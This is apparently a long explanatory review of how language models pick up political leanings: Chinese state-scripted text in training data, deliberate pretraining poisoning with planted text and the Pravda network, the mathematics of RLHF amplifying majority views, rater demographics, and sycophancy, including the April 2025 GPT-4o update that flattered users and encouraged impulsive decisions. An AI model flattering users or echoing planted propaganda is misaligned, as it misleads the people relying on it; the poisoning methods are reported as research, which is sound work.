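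Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had evidently spread through copying and reposting, so a developer who excluded official sites would still collect most of it. The researchers found 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copied wording with whole pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the state material was still 12 times as common. The count shows that anyone who trains on the Chinese web is likely to pick up state-scripted text, but not that a given company did so or that the text changed any answers.

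To test whether commercial models had seen this material, the researchers gave them the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of it. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models had very probably seen them in training rather than guessed them from formulaic official language. This does not show that the phrases influenced the models' opinions, because a model can complete a slogan without expressing the same view in its answers.

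To test for an influence, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics in the same years, and a third on ordinary web pages. All of them then had the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare these models' answers to 144 political questions in Chinese with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

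After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese.

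In this experiment, scripted news made Llama more favorable to China than unscripted news about similar events did, which is hard to explain without the scripting. Ordinary web pages also made Llama more favorable, so part of the explanation may be that people who write in Chinese are more favorable to China whether or not the state intervenes. But censorship removes criticism from those pages, so they aren't free of state influence either. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of scripted news, because Llama was trained on it last and models tend to be influenced most by the most recent text. A commercial model would be trained on it mixed in with everything else.

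If commercial models have learned from the same material, it should affect their answers in Chinese more than those in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favorable answer in each pair without knowing which language the prompts had been in. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75% of the time, compared with 53% for other questions, which is close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% to 88% across four GPT and Claude models. Most of the Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea.

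The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with 952 real ones about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. People had asked ChatGPT most of these and posted the others on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model was more favorable in Chinese. The two tests show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. The views of ordinary Chinese writers could be part of the reason, and so could post-training, since national favoritism also appears after pretraining.

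The final study covered 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Sweden, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. The researchers asked questions about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favorable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were more critical.

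Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern appeared only in answers about the language's own country, so it wasn't caused by a language making models more positive about everything. It also remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

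Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the influence, because the Llama experiment demonstrates a mechanism and the audits found the pattern that mechanism would produce. The size of the influence in commercial models is unknown. Measuring it would mean training large models with and without the state material, which the researchers considered too expensive.

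They expect such influence to be greatest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. A smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggested that public health agencies, not just propaganda departments, can influence models in the same way. The influence can also be unintentional. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, co-author Margaret Roberts stresses that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies try to please those governments.

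The GPT and Claude models in the original audits are now several generations old. Messing (2026), another co-author, reran the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between a country's press freedom and how much answers in its own language favored the government. Every current model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary of its work, reports the same cross-national pattern for GPT-5.5. Messing also found that newer models complete many more of the state phrases. However, according to *Memorization Evidence*, the team's page on this test, the newer models were given different prompts and a higher limit on answer length, so the increase may not be entirely due to the models.

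### Planting text on purpose

If text on the web can influence models by accident, someone could also publish text to influence them deliberately. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined how much difference this would make. Unlike the experiments with partisan news, encyclopedias and Chinese state media, theirs trained models from scratch on ordinary web pages mixed with small amounts of planted text.

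The planted text consisted of short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. It made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. This happened slightly more than 50% of the time without planted text. The table shows how many percentage points that share rose when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens.

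| Parameters in the model | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The base models were easy to influence. In the largest one, planted text raised the figure by 11 points even when it made up only 0.001% of the tokens. But SFT on ordinary chat and safety examples removed much of the effect in small models and nearly all of it in the larger ones. If this trend continues, planted preferences might barely survive in commercial models, which are far larger. That is a big extrapolation, though, and the planted preferences were between companies rather than political opinions.

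In Waight and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, scripted news still had a strong effect after post-training. One likely reason is that Llama was trained on thousands of scripted articles in a row at the end of its pretraining, while the models in Graf and colleagues' experiment were trained on small amounts of planted text mixed with billions of other tokens. Commercial training on the open web is more like Graf and colleagues' experiment, except in languages where a single source provides a large share of the text.

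Planted text also has to reach a training corpus, and most of it would not. Graf and colleagues simulated the usual crawling and filtering of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. They estimated that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. But a campaign can make many attempts, and 0.13% of a corpus would be about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. They warn that smaller languages are more exposed, because it takes less text to dominate them.

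The best-known real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites seem to have few human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead.

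Estimates of the network's success vary widely. In a March 2025 test described by The Decoder, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university.

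Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Data voids could explain why the two results differ. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network had been spreading, and a chatbot looking for information on an obscure one may find few other sources. But both tests were small, and the choice of questions could account for most of the difference.

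Neither test can show that the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training, because many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot can repeat a page that went online yesterday with no change to its weights, and will stop if the page disappears from its search results. What a model learned in pretraining stays until the developer retrains it. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the same questions with web search turned off.

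Search and training are both vulnerable to propaganda because it is usually free. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington research institute, notes that chatbots often direct users to state media because prominent Western news sites charge for access, and that most of those sites also block AI companies' crawlers. Waight and colleagues have the same concern about training data, since state outlets are open to anyone while newspapers such as the *New York Times* are suing to keep their articles out.

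## Why optimizing for approval can magnify a majority view: the mathematics

Preference optimization may explain why the RLHF-trained model in the OpinionQA tests was more one-sided than people are. Copying the training text could make a model lean one way, but it wouldn't explain that difference. Under simplifying assumptions, a short formula gives the model that scores best on RLHF's objective, and that model can be much more one-sided than the raters.

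### Turning choices into rewards

The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B). The probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

exp(r) means e (about 2.718) to the power r. The odds that the rater prefers A, meaning the probability of preferring A divided by the probability of preferring B, are exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose A opposes reducing immigration, B supports it, and 60% of raters prefer A. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a perfectly trained reward model would score A higher by ln 1.5, which is about 0.405.

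### The objective and its solution

RLHF trains the language model to maximize:

average r(y) − β × KL

The average is over the answers y that the model gives to the prompt. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. If p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training give answer y, KL is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to each answer, and positive otherwise. The penalty weight β sets how much extra reward a move away from the starting model must bring to be worthwhile.

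*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that without the penalty, the best policy would be to give the highest-reward answer every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward a single answer to maximizing average reward. The penalty only works against that pressure. In the immigration example, suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. Switching to A every time would raise the average reward by about 0.20 and the KL by about 0.69. Average reward minus the penalty would therefore fall if β is 1 but rise if β is 0.1.

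The exact optimum takes a little algebra. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the two parts of the objective merge into one:

β × average of log[ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / p(y) ]

Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing each term of the sum by Z gives a set of probabilities, q(y), that add up to 1. The objective then equals β × log Z, minus β times the KL divergence of p from q. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p and q are the same:

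p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal RLHF model is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. DPO has the same optimum under the same assumptions.

### Two answers preferred 60 to 40

With only two answers, Z cancels out, and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × 1.5^(1/β)

The table shows how often the ideal model would give answer A, which 60% of raters prefer.

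| Starting model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% of the time | 86% | 90% | over 99% |
| 20% of the time | 27% | 36% | 94% |

If the starting model is evenly split between the two answers and the penalty weight β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the raters' odds, and lowering it to 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, which turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. A larger β shrinks the majority, so with the same even start and a β of 2, the model would give A only 55% of the time.

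The starting model matters as much as the penalty. If it already gives A 80% of the time, its lean and the raters' lean compound, and training raises the share to 86% even when β is 1. A starting lean can also work against the majority view. At the same β, a model that starts at 20% reaches only 27%, so it still mostly gives the answer that fewer raters prefer.

A β of 1 is special only because Bradley-Terry rewards are logarithms of odds. A developer who doubles every reward must also double β to get the same result, so the β values of two training runs are comparable only if their rewards use the same scale.

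### Preference collapse and a correction

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The distortion comes from the objective, so more or better ratings would not prevent it. They also show that replacing KL with other common distance measures does not remove the starting model's influence.

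Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from the smaller OPT-1.3B. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is the reason, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If so, the finding is weak evidence about opinions, because two long answers can take the same stance and still differ a thousandfold in probability. How often a model takes a stance depends on the total probability of all the answers that take it, and two stances can have similar totals even if an answer sampled from one is far more probable than an answer sampled from the other.

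Their correction starts from what the KL penalty contains. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

−KL = entropy of p + average of log p₀(y)

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. The second part favors answers that were already likely under the starting model. Xiao and colleagues keep the entropy, with a weight of 1, and drop the second part. The optimum becomes:

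p(y) = exp(r(y)) / sum of exp(r) over all answers

The formula no longer depends on the starting model. In the example, the model would give A 60% of the time whether it started at 20%, 50% or 80%. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference matching" and prove that no other kind of penalty achieves it, apart from variants whose extra terms don't affect the optimum. They recommend it only for questions without a single correct answer. A model should not get arithmetic wrong 40% of the time because 40% of raters liked the wrong answer.

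The pull toward the starting model also keeps the text readable, so dropping it can make the output unreadable. Almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the entropy term encourages the model to spread probability over them. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each token, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B did better, but one of its answers was just the word "thank" repeated.

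They therefore applied the entropy term only to answers that the starting model considered likely enough, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This shrank the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's by up to 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. But at the setting that produced Llama's 29% reduction, the average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the correction is meant to encourage variety. The researchers compared whole answers rather than stances, so their results don't show whether the method would make a model's political opinions match its raters'.

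### When raters disagree for reasons the data don't record

A 60 to 40 split among raters can mean that every rater is slightly unsure, or that two groups firmly disagree. The reward model can't distinguish these cases if its data doesn't record who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". Its motivating example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the students who need it.

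A Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count if it learns from unlimited comparisons and sees every pair of answers equally often. The Borda count comes from voting theory, where a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison against each of the answers, including itself (which counts as 50%).

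The table uses numbers from their proof, with answers to "Should immigration be reduced?" as labels.

| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a reduction | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Sets out both sides | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Declines to answer | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The argument for a reduction has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. Yet the balanced answer gets the highest reward, because it beats the refusal 90% of the time. If the starting model gives each answer equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal model would give the balanced answer about 81% of the time. Optimizing for approval can therefore favor a broadly acceptable answer over the majority's favorite. But the result can depend on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. Without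 the refusal, the argument for a reduction wins 60% of its comparisons with the balanced answer and gets the highest reward.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to be dishonest. Someone who wants the model to argue for a reduction could reject the balanced answer in every comparison, even when they think the other answer is worse.

Disagreement does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still orders answers by average value if raters' reactions vary in the same way for every answer. Political answers are unlikely to meet this condition, since partisan arguments divide people more than balanced summaries do.

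No other way of processing the comparisons can fully solve the problem. Suppose half of the raters value answer A 3 points more than answer B, and the other half value it 1 point less. A is better by 1 point on average. If instead the first half value A only 1 point more and the second half value it 3 points less, A is worse by 1 point on average. Raters who always choose the answer they value more split 50 to 50 in both cases, so the data are identical.

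### How far the result can fall from average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value people can lose because of this missing information. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted model could provide to the average value provided by the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people could end up with a third of the value they might have had.

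In their analysis, each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model based on those values. A number s describes how closely choices follow values. (They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) An s of about 4.6 means that a rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. This randomness lets the data reflect how strong preferences are, because a rater who strongly prefers an answer picks it more reliably than one who barely prefers it. But this reliability levels off as preferences get stronger, so the data understate intense preferences.

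In an example where s is 4.6, 19% of raters value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, so it wins 50% of comparisons overall. All the answers therefore look equally good, although the special answer's average value is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can identify the special answer except by luck.

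Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 in cases like this, at this value of s and with many possible answers. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can be higher, but it never exceeds about 5.5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with s, because RLHF can change the model only so much, and that change may favor the wrong answer.

Suppose 96% of people value a popular answer at 1, an acceptable answer at 0.22 and a niche answer at 0. The other 4% value the niche answer at 1 and the rest at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve the popular answer, the niche answer gets a higher reward than the acceptable one, because it beats the popular answer 4.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the acceptable one. Now suppose that the starting model almost never gives the popular answer, and that the KL limit is too tight to change this. RLHF can then only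 shift probability between the other two answers, and it shifts it toward the niche one, even though that answer has an average value of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the acceptable one.

This example depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the model tends to give. Such mismatches occur because developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers, as the Olmo 3 team did. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. They also analyze an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mix. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable 2.34 at this value of s. But they acknowledge that a high average value doesn't guarantee fairness to every group.

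### Which stances grow

The examples so far have only two or three answers, whereas a real model can express one stance in countless ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that covers this case. Let g(y) be any measurable trait of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Under the ideal solution, the average of g after training is the starting model's average of g(y) × exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the average of g before training gives:

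change in average g = covariance of g(y) and exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's own answers, and it is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have higher values of exp(r(y)/β). A trait therefore becomes more common if it goes with higher reward among the answers that the model already gives. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a large β in their paper is a small one in this formula.)

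They wrote the theorem to explain sycophancy, but the proof works for any trait with limited values. If g is 1 for answers that support reducing immigration and 0 for all others, the theorem describes how RLHF changes that stance. For a trait that is either present or absent, it becomes:

change in share = share × (1 − share) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The share is the fraction of the starting model's answers that have the trait. m₁ is the average of exp(r(y)/β) among answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among the others. In the 60 to 40 example, with the starting model evenly split and β = 1, setting r(B) = 0 gives m₁ = 1.5, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.25. The change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.1, which raises answer A from 50% to 60%, as before.

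RLHF can make a stance on immigration more common even if raters don't care about the issue. If the starting model's answers against reducing immigration happen to be clearer than its answers in favor, raters who choose the clearer answer will give that stance a higher reward, and its share will grow. The effect is largest when the starting model's answers are evenly split. If the model always takes the same stance, the share × (1 − share) term is zero and RLHF can't change the stance.

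When the penalty is strong, the stance with the higher average reward gains share, but when it is weak, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the starting model's answers support a reduction. One in ten of these scores 2 and the rest score 0, while every answer on the other side scores 0.5. Supporting answers have the lower average reward, 0.2, and with a β of 2 their share falls slightly, to 48%. With a β of 0.5, it rises to 70%.

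The average rewards in turn depend on the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap in average reward equals the average log odds with which raters prefer answers that have the trait to answers that lack it. A stance can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward, for example if it wins nine out of ten pairings with 55% of the votes but gets only 2% in the tenth. For sycophancy, the trait is agreement with whatever the user believes, and there is evidence that raters often reward it.

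### A penalty that stops a trait from growing

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for cases in which the user holds a false belief. It subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with the belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is:

λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

This penalty keeps agreement exactly as common as it was in the starting model, unless RLHF would have made it less common. Among all models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. Rewards still affect the relative probabilities of answers within the agreeing group and within the disagreeing group, so the model keeps most of what it learned about quality.

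The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. Doing so would require software that detects agreement reliably, and the model could learn to endorse a belief in ways the software misses, such as selective framing. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so they suggest one value for all prompts with a false belief. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

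The same algebra could hold a political stance constant, but it would also preserve any skew in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 80% of the time, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 1. Ordinary RLHF would raise A's share to 86%, a penalty on A would keep it at 80%, and preference matching would lower it to 60%. Choosing between the corrections means deciding whether the starting model or the raters should be the reference point, and neither is necessarily balanced or accurate.

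### Where real training departs from the ideal

All these results for RLHF assume a perfectly trained reward model. Real reward models are trained on limited data and often overfit, which can make their scores too extreme. If a reward model doubles the true gap of 0.405, the effect is the same as halving the penalty weight β. With β set to 1, a language model that starts evenly split would then express the majority view 69% of the time instead of 60%. Xiao and colleagues note that adjusting β can partly compensate for such errors, so a β other than 1 isn't always a mistake.

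The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to its starting point and limits the amplification. Stopping early doesn't change the optimum, so further training would keep moving the model in the same direction.

Another assumption is that training can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on other subjects can change its answers about immigration, and the model may be unable to reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem for tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong, and predicts that when the model can't reach the ideal solution and β is small, training will push it toward giving almost the same answer every time. If this also holds for opinions, collapse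 could be worse than the formula implies.

Limited sampling may add to the problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the exact solution never eliminates an answer that the starting model could give. But RLHF algorithms learn from a small number of sampled answers. If a rare stance appears in none of them, its reward can't help preserve it.

Best-of-N sampling avoids the assumptions about training because it doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the best. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar covariance theorem for this method and tested its prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. As N increased, agreement with the user rose on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others. This is expected when the reward model chooses the answers, but the researchers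 had measured the rewards on a different model's answers, so the pattern carried over between models. Measuring how much RLHF amplifies a political stance requires experiments that control the opinions in the training data.

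## What raters and reward models favor

RLHF makes an opinion more common when the answers that express it earn higher rewards. The rewards are supposed to reflect raters' choices, so it matters who the raters are and what they like. But developers build the reward model from an existing language model, whose leanings can also affect the rewards.

### Who the raters are

Developers seldom describe their raters, and the best-documented projects are several years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the models that preceded ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, 53% of these contractors lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United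 States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI gave no such details for GPT-4 or later work.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's raters resembled the groups whose opinions were closest to those of its tuned models, but the resemblance is only in age and education. Most of the raters weren't American, and a young graduate in Southeast Asia doesn't necessarily share the politics of one in California.

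Other projects used different raters. Those for Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also from OpenAI, were more likely to be white and American. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited mostly US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so a few people's tastes could have a large influence.

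Developers' own preferences also affect whom they choose as raters. OpenAI tested whether applicants ranked answers as its researchers did and flagged the same texts as sensitive, a category that included political content. Anthropic instead kept the workers whose conversations with the model were the most sophisticated and varied.

The instructions raters receive can matter as much as who is recruited. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the user wanted. The raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts. The workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

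### How often raters disagree

Pairs of OpenAI's raters agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If raters divided in the same proportion on every comparison, 73% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time.

These figures cover all kinds of requests, so they don't measure how much raters disagree about politics specifically. Only about 8% of the prompts that OpenAI checked in the reward model's training data asked for opinionated content.

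Some of what a reward model learns carries over to raters it wasn't trained on. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their raters, the models predicted the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. But the same company had recruited and screened both groups, so the small drop doesn't show that the models would predict the choices of people with different backgrounds equally well.

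The records also lose information about how strongly raters feel. Anthropic's workers could indicate the strength of each preference, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A mild preference between two answers about immigration therefore counted as much as a strong one.

Raters can disagree because of who they are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarizes research that found people's beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could matter too. If stress pushes many raters' choices in the same direction, collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not average out the bias. They propose ways to test this idea but haven't yet done so.

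### Whether raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied example of a preference that models could learn from raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimated how much each feature changed the odds that a rater would pick an answer. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

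Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as health myths, and had the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 score replies to a user who believed them. A reply that convincingly agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing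 reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. Their errors show that a well-written falsehood can fool people. Fact-checking would help with that, but not with the separate problem of people enjoying agreement.

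Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more sycophantic in some ways, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

An analysis of three datasets suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The datasets were HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often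 they preferred the one that agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable. Raters also often strongly preferred agreement where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter people.

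A narrower version of this explanation still holds. Political opinions most resemble the contested moral claims in the table, for which the preference for agreement was substantial in two of the three datasets. As the researchers acknowledge, a model could also learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even if raters mostly reward it when the user is right. RLHF can magnify a small difference in reward when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

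The differences between the columns may come partly from the raters' roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick the answer they like, whereas the Community Alignment project was set up to study diverse values. But the datasets also contain different conversations and different models' answers, so the table can't isolate the effect of the raters.

When a language model does the rating, the written criteria it is given can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasizing the values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. This shows that well-meant criteria can encourage sycophancy, but randomly chosen values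 had effects in both directions, so it doesn't show that such criteria usually do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

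OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

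Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like sycophantic answers.

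OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The account is credible because the company had access to the training details, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the thumbs data from the other changes, so it's unclear how much that data contributed. The episode wasn't about a political leaning, since a sycophantic model sides with users whatever their politics.

### Political leanings in reward models

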